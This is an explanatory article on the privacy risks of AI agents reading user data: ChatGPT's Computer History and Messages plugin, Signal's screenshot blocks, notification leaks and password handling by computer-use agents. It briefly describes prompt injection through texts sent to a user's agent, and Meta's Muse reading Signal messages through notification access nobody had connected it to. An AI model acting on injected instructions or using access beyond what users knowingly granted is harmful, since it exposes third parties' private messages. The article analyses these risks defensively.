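macOS does put extra barriers around some folders, and OpenAI uses one for the event files. Kaspersky found that only ChatGPT, and apps to which the user has given specific permission, can open them. The summaries sit in an ordinary folder outside that barrier. This seems the wrong way round, because OpenAI has given better protection to the copy that lasts two days than to the one that has no end date.

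Malware can't read most of Recall's redesigned archive until the owner unlocks it, but malware on Ben's Mac could immediately copy every summary saved since he turned the feature on. Kaspersky adds that a thief wouldn't have to sift through months of activity, because the model has already condensed it into text that would help a fraudster write a convincing email that appears to come from Ben's boss. Kaspersky sells security software for Macs, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but OpenAI itself warns that other programs can read the files.

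An advantage of plain text is that Ben can see exactly what the files contain. With Chronicle, OpenAI suggested that people who wanted Codex to forget something could delete the file or edit out the relevant sentence. An encrypted database would be harder to inspect with ordinary tools, but OpenAI could encrypt the files and have the app decrypt them when Ben wants to read or change one. OpenAI's release notes up to October 30 list no such change.

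### What the controls can and cannot do

OpenAI has still been more careful about consent than Microsoft was with the first version of Recall, which was on by default. Computer History is off by default, and in a Business or Enterprise account, an administrator must allow it before each employee can choose to turn it on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, judged these layers of consent more careful than those in most launches. An administrator at a hospital or law firm can keep the feature away from staff who handle confidential records, but someone with a personal Pro account decides alone.

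Exclusion lists also reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions in a website or document as if they came from its user. OpenAI warns that both recorders increase this risk because they feed the model whatever the user is looking at. Content from a website that Ben excludes should not reach the model through Computer History.

The pause control, in the Mac's menu bar, is the one most relevant to Amira. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* advises people to pause collection during communications unless the others involved have agreed. To follow this advice, Ben would have to ask Amira in advance or pause before opening her message, when he doesn't yet know it is about her health. The MacStories reviewer doubted that many people would do this, even though pausing takes only a click. Excluding the messaging app is more reliable, because Ben has to remember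 only once.

### Deleting a chat and deleting a memory

Suppose Ben did ask ChatGPT about visiting Amira in December and now wants to remove every mention of the clinic. Deleting that chat may not be enough, because ChatGPT could also have created a saved memory from it. Saved memories belong to his ChatGPT account and are separate from the summary files on his Mac.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the company stores saved memories separately from chats. Deleting a chat doesn't remove any saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory doesn't remove the chat, so Ben has three things to delete.

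| What Ben deletes | The chat | The saved memory | The summary on his Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat | Goes within 30 days, with some exceptions | Stays | Stays |
| The saved memory | Stays | Goes, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Stays |
| The entry in Computer History | Stays | Stays | Goes |

The exceptions for chats cover legal and security obligations, and content that OpenAI has separated from the user's identity.

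Some other controls sound more thorough than they are. If Ben selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT should bring up the clinic less often, but the source remains. If he turns Memory off, his past chats stay, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if he turns it on again. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats, which stay out of the ordinary history and search until the user enters a PIN or unlocks them with the device. Locking a chat doesn't shorten its retention period or remove what ChatGPT has already remembered. A temporary chat would have prevented one of the copies, because these chats don't create memories unless the user later saves them as regular chats.

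The summary on the Mac may be the hardest to find. Computer History lets Ben delete a single entry, or everything from the last ten minutes, the last hour, the last day or all time. By December, he could remove the summary from that Monday in September only by deleting that entry or the whole history. If he works eight hours a day, five days a week, he could have more than 3,000 summaries to look through. He could ask Codex to search them, but that might send the line about Amira to OpenAI as part of another chat. An ordinary text search on the Mac would find it without making a new copy.

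## ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin and the people on the other end

On August 20, 2026, a week after Computer History came out, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and send texts through the Messages app on a Mac. Computer History records its user's activity continuously and turns it into memory files. OpenAI says the plugin opens Messages only when the user asks for something that requires it, so it should produce far fewer copies. But many of the texts it reads come from people who never installed ChatGPT, and nobody asks for their permission.

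### What the plugin can do

MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin can search and analyse conversations, draft replies and send them. It can access iMessages, which Apple encrypts end to end, as well as SMS and RCS texts. RCS is a newer standard that supports end-to-end encryption between some Apple and Android phones. OpenAI suggests, for example, asking ChatGPT to offer a friend some free evenings for dinner, or to find birthdays in the user's messages and add them to a calendar. The plugin runs on Macs with Apple's own chips and is available on every ChatGPT plan, but only in Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, and Codex, its agent for programming.

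Sataua reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026) that the plugin uses permissions macOS already offered, not a special connection built by Apple. The user must let ChatGPT control other apps through AppleScript, Apple's automation language, and the accessibility interface. The user must also grant Full Disk Access, because Messages stores its conversations in a database on the Mac's disk.

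Full Disk Access is much broader than the task requires. The privacy company Proton points out that it also covers Mail, Safari's browsing history and local backups, and that macOS has no technical safeguard to confine ChatGPT to Messages. A later update could use the same permission for something else without asking the user again. Proton sells a competing AI assistant, so it has a reason to emphasize this, but the permission is just as broad for any app that has it.

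The control on sending is narrower, and by default the user approves each message and its recipients. iClarified (2026) reports that the user can instead choose "Always allow sending to this chat", although OpenAI warns that this removes the final review. The review also helps against prompt injection, since anyone who knows Ben's number can text him instructions meant for his agent.

### Where Amira's message goes

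Suppose Amira, who has never used ChatGPT, sends Ben an iMessage saying that the clinic has a slot on Thursday. The message is encrypted in transit and arrives on his phone and his Mac. Ben then asks ChatGPT Work to summarise the messages he missed from her. His request can create new copies of Amira's message at several points.

| New copy | When it arises | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Text that OpenAI's model processes | When ChatGPT summarises the conversation | Not clear at launch |
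| The chat on Ben's Mac | By default | Ben deletes it |
| The chat on OpenAI's servers | If Ben chooses cloud storage, and possibly otherwise | Ben deletes it, and OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with some exceptions |
| A saved memory | If Memory is on and OpenAI allows it for this source | Ben deletes it separately |
| Training data for future models | If Ben's settings and OpenAI's rules both allow it | Nothing, once training has used it |
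| A calendar entry | If Ben asks for one | Ben deletes it |

OpenAI told Sataua that the plugin runs locally by default, but ChatGPT's large models run in data centres, so Amira's words have to leave the Mac before a model can summarise them. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* complained that OpenAI's release notes did not specify which parts of a conversation are sent for processing. Even Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, had to correct its first account of how OpenAI processes the data.

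OpenAI has also given different accounts of where these chats are stored. In July, it wrote that Work threads on the desktop "remain on that computer", a sentence that Willison (2026) quoted as part of an unsuccessful attempt to clarify the product. In August, it told Sataua that message content stays on the Mac unless the user chooses to store the chat in the cloud. But by October, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* warned that OpenAI might keep a chat's messages and the context of a task on its servers "even when work runs locally". The warning covers Work in general and mentions no exception for the Messages plugin, though there could be one. OpenAI also says that when someone deletes a Codex chat locally, it schedules the chat for deletion from its own systems, which implies that it sometimes holds a copy.

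Proton lists model training as on by default for Free, Go, Plus and Pro users and off by default for Business, Enterprise and Edu. However, OpenAI says that the setting applies only to eligible content and that some connected sources have extra restrictions. For instance, OpenAI does not train its general models on data accessed directly from connected Google apps, even when the user's setting would allow it. Proton assumes that Messages has no such exemption, a question OpenAI could settle by making a similar promise for Messages.

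Since late October, a separate plugin has let ChatGPT edit iCloud calendars. If Ben offers to drive Amira to the clinic, he might ask ChatGPT to block out Thursday morning. Knodel and colleagues note that Apple does not encrypt iCloud calendars end to end, even for users who turn on its strongest protection. Apple could therefore read the appointment in Ben's calendar, even though it could not read it in Amira's message.

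The archive can also contain credentials. Proton lists passwords and authentication codes among the contents of people's messages, and a password someone texted long ago may still work.

### Walsh, Richardson and OpenAI

Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Sataua that the integration was among the most dangerous things he had seen in technology. He accepts that it leaves Apple's encryption mathematically intact. But he argues that people encrypt messages to keep third parties out, so if another company's system can read a message before encryption or after decryption, "you have broken the fundamental concept." He compares the plugin to spyware and stresses that his own contacts would never learn he had installed it. He also worries about a "side door," because hackers, insiders or governments could go to OpenAI for copies of messages that Apple could not give them.

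Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, said calling the feature "spyware" was "a little too strong", because spyware takes data without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user grants access. But he saw "significant risk" in opening a previously secure channel, and said people who let companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic read their messages lose many of the benefits of end-to-end encryption.

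OpenAI replies that ChatGPT builds no index of the user's messages, reads them only after a request that specifically needs them, and keeps their content on the Mac by default. Under these limits, Amira loses nothing if Ben installs the plugin but never asks about his messages. Local storage would also mean that OpenAI often has no stored copy to hand over.

An explicit request can still be broad. If Ben asks what Amira said today, ChatGPT should need to read only one conversation, but if he asks for every birthday, it may have to search years of texts from everyone he knows. Local storage limits how long OpenAI holds a message but doesn't prevent OpenAI from processing it. Walsh's complaint was that OpenAI reads any messages at all without the other person knowing, and OpenAI's response addressed only how much it reads and keeps.

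Richardson seems closest to the truth. Encryption still protects Amira's message on its way to Ben, so it still serves part of its purpose. Calling the software "spyware" also puts the blame on it, when Ben, whom Amira chose to trust, let it in. But even with Ben's permission, Amira can no more detect the software than he could detect real spyware.

### Could Ben always have copied the message?

Freedom of the Press Foundation calls this "a human trust problem" more than a technology problem. Amira's contacts could always have taken screenshots of her messages, including those on Signal, and stored them with any cloud company. On this view, she should ask whether Ben respects her privacy, as she would have before AI.

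The objection is stronger here than it was for Recall or Computer History. Those products copy messages without being asked, whereas the plugin does so only when Ben asks. OpenAI also wasn't the first to offer such a tool. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes an extension that has let the company's Claude assistant read and send messages on a Mac since March. The messaging company Wire points out that applications have had this ability in various forms for years, but people previously had to copy messages by hand, export them or use specialised software. Wire sells a rival product, but it is right that this effort used to limit how much people shared.

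Ben has to read a message before he can decide to copy it, but he asks ChatGPT for a summary because he has not read the messages. If Amira had written "please keep this to yourself" above the news about the clinic, ChatGPT would have processed both sentences before Ben saw either. Walsh separates the two cases differently, saying that a screenshot breaks someone's trust but does not let a third party into the conversation. That is not quite convincing, since a screenshot uploaded to ChatGPT also reaches OpenAI.

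The plugin can also do some things that a screenshot can't. The Next Web points out that ChatGPT can summarise whom a user talks to and what about, which is more revealing than any single text. Ben could in principle have worked this out by hand, but it would have taken so long that he never would have done it.

The objection holds for a conversation that Ben has read and knowingly hands over, but it is much weaker for a search of his conversations with everybody he knows.

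### When AI processing is compatible with encryption

In a paper first published in December 2024, Knodel and colleagues asked whether an AI system could process encrypted messages without breaking the guarantee of encryption. They were responding to companies building assistants into messaging apps and to a growing shortage of public training text, which made private messages more tempting to developers. Companies that had once profited from being unable to read their users' messages now had reasons to want access. Knodel and colleagues concluded that some technical arrangements could preserve the guarantee and others could not, and they made recommendations on training, processing, disclosure and consent.

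They rule out training shared AI models on encrypted messages, because the strict definition of confidentiality also covers anything derived from a message. Training adjusts a model's parameters in response to its data, so the finished model is partly derived from the messages, and other people then use it.

Other processing may be compatible with encryption if it meets certain conditions. It should happen on the user's own device where possible. If it happens elsewhere, third parties must be unable to see or use the message, or anything derived from it, without breaking the encryption. The content must also be used only to fulfil that user's requests. The condition about third parties may sound paradoxical, because a model on a server normally needs readable text, but the paper discusses technical designs that might achieve it. A company's promise not to look would not be enough, since encryption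 is supposed to make such promises unnecessary.

The recommendation on disclosure is that messaging companies should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content of any conversation by default. The reasoning is that confidentiality is the essence of an encrypted messaging product, so a company that gives it away by default is no longer providing what it advertises.

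Finally, AI features in encrypted systems should generally be off until the user opts in. The paper says meaningful consent is complex and depends on how finely people can choose what to share, how clear the choice is, how they can change it over time and what happens in groups.

### How the plugin measures up

The paper predates the plugin, and its recommendations are mainly for companies that add AI to their own encrypted services. OpenAI does not run iMessage, and it could argue that Ben is simply showing someone a letter, which, according to the paper, no encryption can prevent. The paper's conditions are still a useful standard for judging what happens to Amira's message, but the judgements that follow are not the paper's findings.

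On training, the plugin passes if Ben has a Business account with the default settings. It fails if he has a Pro account and leaves training on, and OpenAI treats message content as eligible for training.

The plugin does worse on processing. ChatGPT can search the database on the Mac, but OpenAI can technically see any text its servers summarise, so the plugin fails the condition about third parties whatever Ben's settings are. It probably also falls short on processing messages on the device where possible. EFF reports that Apple's own summaries of message notifications come from models on the device, so summarising a short conversation does not need a data centre, though analysing ten years of messages might. The condition that content be used only for the user's requests allows a memory that helps Ben later, but not training.

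Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* shows that OpenAI has accepted stricter terms elsewhere. When people use ChatGPT through Apple's extension without signing in, OpenAI must use their information only to fulfil the request. OpenAI may not train on that information, or store it unless the law requires it. If they sign in, their ChatGPT account settings apply. Terms like those for signed-out users would bring the Messages plugin into line on training and exclusive use, though OpenAI's servers would still receive the text.

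Under the disclosure recommendation, Apple can keep advertising iMessage as end-to-end encrypted, because the plugin is off by default and belongs to another company. By that standard, nobody has misled Amira. But the recommendation applies to the defaults a messaging company sets, while Amira's exposure depends on what Ben has installed, so she gets no warning even if everyone complies.

OpenAI deserves credit for leaving the plugin off by default and requiring several separate permissions, though all of them come from Ben and none from the people he messages. Ben can give ChatGPT standing permission to send in one chat at a time, but Full Disk Access opens all his conversations at once and lasts until he revokes it. Proton sensibly advises revoking it whenever the plugin is not in use, but few people are likely to keep doing so.

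### Whose consent could count in a group

In a group chat, one member with the plugin exposes the whole thread. Suppose each recipient has the same probability p of using an agent that reads messages, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n recipients uses one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in twenty uses such an agent, there is a 5% chance that Ben does when Amira writes to him alone, about a 40% chance that someone does in a group of ten friends, and about a 64% chance in a group of twenty. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and friends tend to have similar habits, so real groups would vary more. But Amira would be wise to assume that somebody in a large group uses one.

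Ben can reasonably consent for the messages he wrote, but it is harder to see how he could consent for Amira's. Requiring everyone's agreement would respect her wishes, but it would let any member of a group of fifty veto the feature for the rest. It also wouldn't settle what to do about messages from people who have left the group.

Having the agent skip messages from anyone who had not agreed seems more workable, but other people's replies could still reveal what was in those messages. If Ben replied "Good luck at the clinic on Thursday", his message would reveal what Amira had written. And if the appointment was for Amira's sister, the person with the most at stake would not be in the chat. The rule would also need Apple's help, because OpenAI cannot know Amira's preference unless Messages transmits it.

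Until then, the only method is to ask contacts for permission first, as Proton suggests. But Amira could easily be the one who has to ask her friends not to show her messages to ChatGPT. Knodel and colleagues argue that encrypted apps protect vulnerable people partly because everybody uses them, so using one attracts no attention. Amira would lose some of that protection by asking, because the request suggests that she has something to hide.

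The same problem is more serious for lawyers. In *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, the law firm Holland & Hart told lawyers to consider how the plugin affects confidentiality. A lawyer can keep the plugin off her own Mac, but she can't control whether her client installs it.

### Whether the sender finds out

The Messages plugin does not notify senders that an agent is reading their messages. Benamar's article for CircleID describes the same problem with AI agents in general.

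Some assistants are visible because they take part in the conversation. Meta AI can join existing WhatsApp chats, where the other members see its replies. A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets people text the agent through iMessage. Anthropic says the agent's owner can list the contacts who may reach it or approve them with a pairing code, and that in groups it can respond only when someone addresses it. A contact who has paired with the agent presumably knows it is there. But these controls govern who can give the agent instructions, and the plugin reads the same database on the Mac as any other tool of this kind. None of these systems notifies Amira when an agent on Ben's side reads her message without replying.

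EFF wants phone makers to let users control AI access app by app, as they already can with location, and to add a mode that keeps AI processing on the device. Both would help Ben be careful, but he would control these settings and Amira would not see them. Signal has blocked screenshots of its app on Windows, but Amira wrote to Ben through Apple's app, so similar protection would have to come from Apple. Sataua asked the company whether it was considering additional safeguards, and it did not immediately respond.

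Apple could in principle mark a conversation when a participant's Mac has given an AI app access to Messages. The mark would reveal something about Ben's software to everyone he texts, which he might fairly resent. A missing mark would not prove that a message stayed out of ChatGPT, since he could still paste it in by hand. But if Amira saw the mark, she would know to phone him instead.

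## Signal's screenshot blocks on Windows, iPhone and Android

Suppose Amira sends her message about the clinic through Signal instead of Apple's Messages. Signal can't stop Ben from installing an agent, but it can try to keep its own window out of screenshots on his devices. It began doing this on Windows 11 in May 2025, because of Recall, and added similar protection on iPhones and Android phones on November 20, 2026. The protection is on by default, so it can help Amira even if Ben has never thought about the problem.

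### A black rectangle on Windows 11

On Windows, an app can mark its window with a digital rights management (DRM) flag, which film and television services use to prevent copying. Screenshots show an empty rectangle in place of a flagged window. Signal set this flag on its own window, as jlund (2025) explained in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*. According to Microsoft's documentation, flagged content won't appear in Recall "or any other screenshot application", so Ben can't take an ordinary screenshot of the chat either.

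Signal used a tool meant for films because Microsoft offered developers nothing designed for private messages. Only users could exclude an app from Recall. Recall already skipped private browsing windows by default, and jlund argued that private messages deserve at least as much caution. The comparison is good because it shows that Microsoft could exclude a whole category of windows.

Signal calls the setting Screen security. Ben can turn it off in the privacy settings, but Signal first warns him that Windows may then capture his chats and use them for features that may not be private. While it is on, Recall has no picture of Amira's message, so it can't extract text or compute vectors from one. This is better than any retention setting because there are no derived copies to delete later. Freedom of the Press Foundation gave journalists the simpler advice to leave Recall off unless they specifically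 need it.

### What Signal changed on phones

The phone blocks target assistants that come with the operating system. Siri AI, the new Siri in iOS 27, can answer questions about whatever is on the user's screen (Apple, 2026). Google's Gemini has a similar feature called screen context. Whittaker (2026) announced the blocks in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, writing that such an assistant makes the data it captures available to whatever local database or remote server it is using at the time. Signal has no control over the data after that.

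On iOS 27, Signal prevents screenshots of the app. The anoni.net community, which publishes privacy news, examined Signal's source code for *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) and reports that the block also covers the App Switcher, where the iPhone shows small pictures of recently used apps. The setting is called Block Siri AI, but it also stops Ben's own screenshots. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, an article for EFF, Klosowski (2026) calls the block a useful new barrier and notes that people only have to update the app to get it.

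On Android, when Signal detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen, it turns on Screen security, which blocks all screenshots in Signal until the user turns it off. Signal chose this method because, on many Android phones other than Google's Pixel, an app that blocks screenshots can't reliably detect when someone tries to take one. If the block were always on, a user's screenshots would fail and Signal couldn't explain why. When Signal turns on the block, it shows a prompt that lets the user turn the block off. According to the source code, the prompt then doesn't reappear for 90 days.

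The Android version is therefore more convenient but less certain to work. It helps only on phones where Signal can detect the assistant, and it has to act before the assistant receives the screenshot, whereas the iPhone block is already in place. Android users who want the same certainty can turn on Screen security manually. Pogorelec (2026) took a screenshot inside the app for *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, and it showed only Signal's logo on a white background. This was an ordinary screenshot, so it is only indirect evidence of what an assistant would receive.

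| System | What starts the block | What it prevents | How the user can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | On by default | Recall's snapshots and other screenshots of Signal | Screen security, after a warning |
| iOS 27 | On by default | Screenshots in Signal and its picture in the App Switcher | Block Siri AI |
| Android | Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen | Screenshots in Signal from then on | Screen security, or the prompt |
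| macOS | Signal has no block | Nothing | Does not apply |

### Why the Mac has no block

Signal found no programming interface on the Mac that reliably blocks screenshots. According to anoni.net, macOS can protect a window against continuous screen recording, but most agents read apps by taking separate screenshots. Signal can only advise people with macOS 27 to exclude the app in Siri's settings.

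The gap is becoming more important. On November 19, the day before Signal's announcement, Google began letting Gemini operate Macs (Keverenge, 2026, *Signal is blocking screenshots*). The gap also matters more in the European Union, where Apple (2026) said in June that it would offer Siri AI on Macs but not on iPhones and iPads at launch, because of a dispute with regulators. If Ben lives in Paris, he may have Siri AI on his laptop, where Signal can't block it, but not on his phone, where it can.

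A screenshot block on the Mac would still not stop some of the products that have caused concern. ChatGPT's Computer History takes text from the accessibility interface, and its Messages plugin reads a database on the disk, so neither needs a screenshot.

### People who need a picture of the screen

The block stops an assistant's screenshots, but it also stops those that a person has a good reason to take. Someone who receives threats on Signal may want to show them to the police, for example. jlund acknowledges that some screen readers and magnifiers may not work correctly with the Windows block on. A magnifier that enlarges a picture of the screen could show a person with poor eyesight an empty space instead of the chat.

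All these people can turn the block off, but then they and everyone who writes to them lose the protection. On Windows, they can recover most of it by leaving Recall off or adding Signal to Recall's list of excluded apps. On an iPhone with iOS 27.2, they can exclude Signal from Siri in Apple's settings and then allow screenshots in Signal, because the two controls work separately. Android has no equivalent setting for a single app, so they would have to turn off Gemini's screen context for all apps. Anyone who needs just one picture can photograph the screen with another phone.

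Signal's screenshot block on iOS 27 seems to be on by default for Chinese speakers too, although Siri AI worked in only six languages as of November 29, and Chinese was not one of them. These users lose screenshots to keep out an assistant they can't yet use in their own language. For most people, the block is an annoyance they can turn off in a few seconds, but it could make the app unusable for someone who depends on a magnifier until they find the right setting, which may itself be hard to read without one.

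### Notifications

A notification can show the text of a message outside Signal's window. In November 2026, Reuters tested whether Muse, Meta's AI agent, could read Signal messages. Staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, helped. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) reports that Muse retrieved the text of messages on Android through its access to notifications, although nobody had connected it to Signal. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

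Reuters was following up complaints by Meta employees, one of whom reported that Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer a Signal message from her sister (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'*). Meta's spokesperson called the examples isolated incidents and said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may be true, but someone who grants access to notifications during setup could easily not realise that this includes encrypted messages. The employee found out because Muse sent her a reminder, but her sister would have received no such sign.

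Notifications can also expose a disappearing message before its timer starts, which screenshots do not, because Signal starts the timer only when the recipient reads the message. If Ben's phone shows Amira's message in a notification at noon and he reads it in Signal at six, an agent with access to notifications could have had the text for six hours before the timer started.

Ben can prevent this by hiding the text in Signal's notifications, and EFF suggests limiting what they show. He would then have to open the app to see what each message is about. He could instead deny the agent access to notifications. He would still see the text in them, but the agent couldn't help with notifications from other apps.

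### Accessibility permissions and files

The accessibility interface is a harder problem for Signal. Screen readers use it to read the text of messages and press buttons for blind people. Some agents ask for the same permission to do the same things. Whittaker writes that many third-party agents rely on accessibility settings "meant to empower actual people", and objects to their use as "a skeleton key". Users are encouraged to grant these deep permissions during setup, often before they know what the agent will do with them.

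Blocking screenshots does not remove the text that an app supplies to a screen reader. Signal could keep agents out by withholding that text, but this would make the app useless to many blind people, a much greater loss than the ability to take screenshots. The operating system is better placed to solve the problem because it can give assistive software and agents different permissions. Apple has begun to do this on the Mac. Bot Mutiny reports that Apple told Reuters an update had restricted the accessibility route and introduced permissions specifically for agents. The boundary between assistive software and agents won't always be clear, since a blind person might well want an AI agent to describe a photo or operate a badly designed app. But that person could knowingly grant the agent permission, and other people wouldn't have to give an agent all the access a screen reader needs.

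Signal also warns in its announcement that an agent could retrieve content from files already on the device. The ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages shows this is realistic, though for a different app.

Signal's settings apply only to the device they are on, so even if Amira turns on every protection on her phone, Ben's Mac can still expose her messages.

### Apple's list and Google's switches

Apple added its own list in October 2026 with iOS 27.2. Under Excluded Apps in Siri's settings, a user can choose apps that Siri, search and suggestions may not read. Klosowski (2026) wrote in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that this met EFF's request for app-by-app control, which EFF had wanted even if it meant losing some features. For example, a user who excludes Signal can't call up Siri to ask about a Signal message on the screen.

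The list came a little over a month after iOS 27, which made Siri harder to avoid. In September, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) reported that Apple had merged Siri with Spotlight, the iPhone's search tool. Pulling down on the screen to look for an app or a contact now also opened Siri.

Excluded Apps applies to Apple's own features. It was not designed to restrict Muse or ChatGPT, which depend on other permissions. It is still the best control Apple offers ordinary users, and the only one Signal recommends on a Mac.

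Google divides the same decision among several settings.

The first controls connected apps. In the Gemini app, Ben can switch off any app he doesn't want Gemini to use. This matters for WhatsApp, which people can link to Gemini to send messages, but Signal has no such link. Ben might also connect Google's own apps, such as Calendar. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* states that the company uses data from these apps to give Gemini insights about the user's relationships and "people in your world", and to train AI models. If Ben copies Amira's appointment into a connected Google calendar, Signal's block can't protect that copy.

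Notifications have a separate control. When EFF examined Gemini, before iOS 27 came out, Gemini could not read notifications by default. Users could give it access through a feature called Utilities, which could then read, summarise and answer notifications from Signal and WhatsApp. EFF could not tell from Google's documentation what the company collected or stored when this happened. Google replied that it builds technical protections and gives users tools to control their experience, which did not answer the question. To withdraw access, users had to leave Gemini and change the Google app's permissions in Android's settings.

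Screen context has two switches, one for text from the screen and one for screenshots. Both apply to every app, so as of November 29, Ben could not let Gemini read his recipes without also letting it read Signal. With both switches off, he can still use "Ask about…" to show Gemini a screen, which seems reasonable because he decides each time. At the end of November, screen context worked only in English, so for now many Android users don't have to worry about it.

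Another setting determines how long Google keeps the user's exchanges with Gemini. According to EFF, Gemini stored them indefinitely by default, and for 72 hours if the user turned the history off. A message that Ben showed to Gemini could therefore outlast Amira's 24-hour timer even if he had turned the history off.

### Should the user, the developer or the system decide?

An exclusion list leaves the choice to the phone's owner, but it works only if the owner finds and uses it, so Amira has to rely on Ben to do so. A developer's opt-out would let Signal mark its app once and expect every assistant on that system to stay out of it. An operating-system default would exclude some kinds of content without any action by the user or the developer.

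| Control | Example | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's exclusion list | Apple's Excluded Apps | Every user | Many people will never open it |
| A developer's opt-out | Signal's screenshot blocks, as a crude substitute | The developer | A developer could shut out agents that users want |
| An operating-system default | Recall skipping private browsing windows | The company that makes the system | The company decides what to exclude and can change its mind |

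The difference is largest in groups, and the earlier calculation for group chats can be extended to include a control. Let p again be the probability that a recipient uses an agent that reads messages, and let c be the share of those recipients whom the control protects. The chance that an agent can read a message to n people is then

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

With p at 5% and ten friends, the chance was about 40% without any control. It falls to about 37% if one in ten of the people with agents uses an exclusion list, and to about 10% if a developer's opt-out protects eight in ten of them. These figures are invented, and a real opt-out might protect fewer people, but an exclusion list would have to be extremely popular to protect as many.

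Letting developers decide is open to serious objections. Ben owns his phone, and he may have good reasons to want an agent to read his messages, especially if he can't easily read them himself. A shopping app could also use an opt-out to stop agents from comparing its prices, and claim to be protecting privacy. An opt-out would restrain only software that the operating system can control, so it would do little against malware that exploits a flaw.

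Letting users overrule the developer, as Signal already does with its screenshot blocks, would answer most of the first objection. Ben would not need to know how to keep the agent out, because it would be blocked unless he chose to allow it. The objection about shopping apps is harder to answer. An operating-system company could limit the opt-out to apps for messages, health or passwords, but it would then have to judge which apps qualify, and Apple, Google and Microsoft all have their own assistants to promote. It seems better to let every developer opt out and every user overrule them. Users could still allow an agent to compare prices, and those who had never thought about their messages would have some protection.

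Apple already has an opt-in rule for one way Siri gets information from apps. It says Siri's understanding of a user's personal information extends to other companies' apps when their developers connect them to Spotlight, so a developer can keep an app out by doing nothing. Screen reading has the opposite default, and Siri can read an app's screen unless somebody blocks it. Apple has not explained why the rules differ, and the screen can contain information just as private.

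### Signal's demands and the replies

Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, well-documented way to opt an app out of AI access and processing without damaging the app's main functions. The opt-out would cover the screen, files, notifications and the other channels through which software exchanges data. It would close several of the gaps that a screenshot block leaves open and let people take screenshots again.

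Signal also wants the companies to document how their agents obtain and process data. Whittaker writes that Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS to learn what happens when these systems access an app. Signal has an interest in protecting its app, but EFF had similar trouble with Google's documentation. Poor documentation also makes the existing blocks fragile. If Google changed how Gemini reads the screen, Signal's detection on Android might stop working, and Signal would have to discover this for itself. Whittaker adds that processing data in protected areas of remote servers would not meet these demands, because the companies would still decide how much privacy to guarantee.

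Microsoft and Google declined to comment on the announcement, and Apple did not immediately respond, according to *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026). Google and Apple may be more receptive in private. Whittaker says she is cautiously optimistic because both companies are talking to Signal about how their systems should treat apps like it. Apple has also made two useful changes recently, Excluded Apps and separate permissions for agents on the Mac, but neither lets Signal opt out for all its users.

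In 2025, jlund wrote that Signal would have to stop supporting a platform that no longer allowed it to protect privacy. Signal still supports macOS, though it admits it can't block screenshots there. Dropping macOS would probably do more harm than good, because Ben would still have his Mac, and he and Amira might move their conversation to an app that doesn't block screenshots on any system.

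## How computer-use agents sign in with passwords

Websites have long covered passwords with dots as people type them, which partly protects the passwords from screenshots. But the dots don't help when an agent has to type the password.

Suppose Amira asks an agent to move her Thursday appointment on the clinic's website, which requires her password. The number of copies of the password this creates depends mostly on who enters it.

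### When the agent types the password

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want its Claude models to operate a computer, describes the process. Claude requests an action, such as a click. The developer's software carries it out and returns the result, often with a screenshot, and Claude chooses the next action. Anthropic advises developers not to give the model login information, in case someone steals it. If Claude needs to log in somewhere and they can't avoid sharing this information, Anthropic suggests putting the username and password in the prompt.

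When Claude reaches the clinic's password field, it issues a "type" command containing the literal text to enter. The next screenshot shows only dots, but the password is already in both the prompt and the command. Anthropic's sample software adds every command to the task's history and sends the whole history back to the model at each step, as the context the model uses to choose its next action.

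If the task takes 40 steps and Claude types the password at step 5, the software sends the copy in the prompt 40 times and the copy in the command 35 times. The model needs only one of these 75 copies to type the password. A program that logged every request in full would store all 75.

Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* tells business customers that the company deletes screenshots within 30 days by default. But the password appears as dots in the screenshots. The readable copies are in the text of the record, which Anthropic's general retention rules cover. The developer's software may also keep its own record of the task for as long as the developer likes.

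Chat apps also keep copies of passwords that users type into them. OpenAI kept conversations with ChatGPT agent, a computer-use agent it has since withdrawn, until the user deleted them and for up to 90 days afterward. If a user typed a password into one of those chats and has neither deleted the chat nor changed the password, a working copy probably still exists.

Developers can keep the password out of the model's commands. In one example in the documentation for Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, an agent types a made-up password in full. Playwright also lets the model type a placeholder, which the tool replaces with the real password before the text reaches the page. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, recommends this kind of separation. It advises that agents should "never treat secrets as normal text" and that developers should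 also remove secrets from prompts, memories and logs. According to the survey, such controls take more engineering and can make users sign in more often.

### When someone else fills in the field

If Amira types the password into the website herself, a screenshot the agent takes afterwards shows only dots. But an agent that controls the mouse could click "show password", perhaps by mistake, and some agents read a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it.

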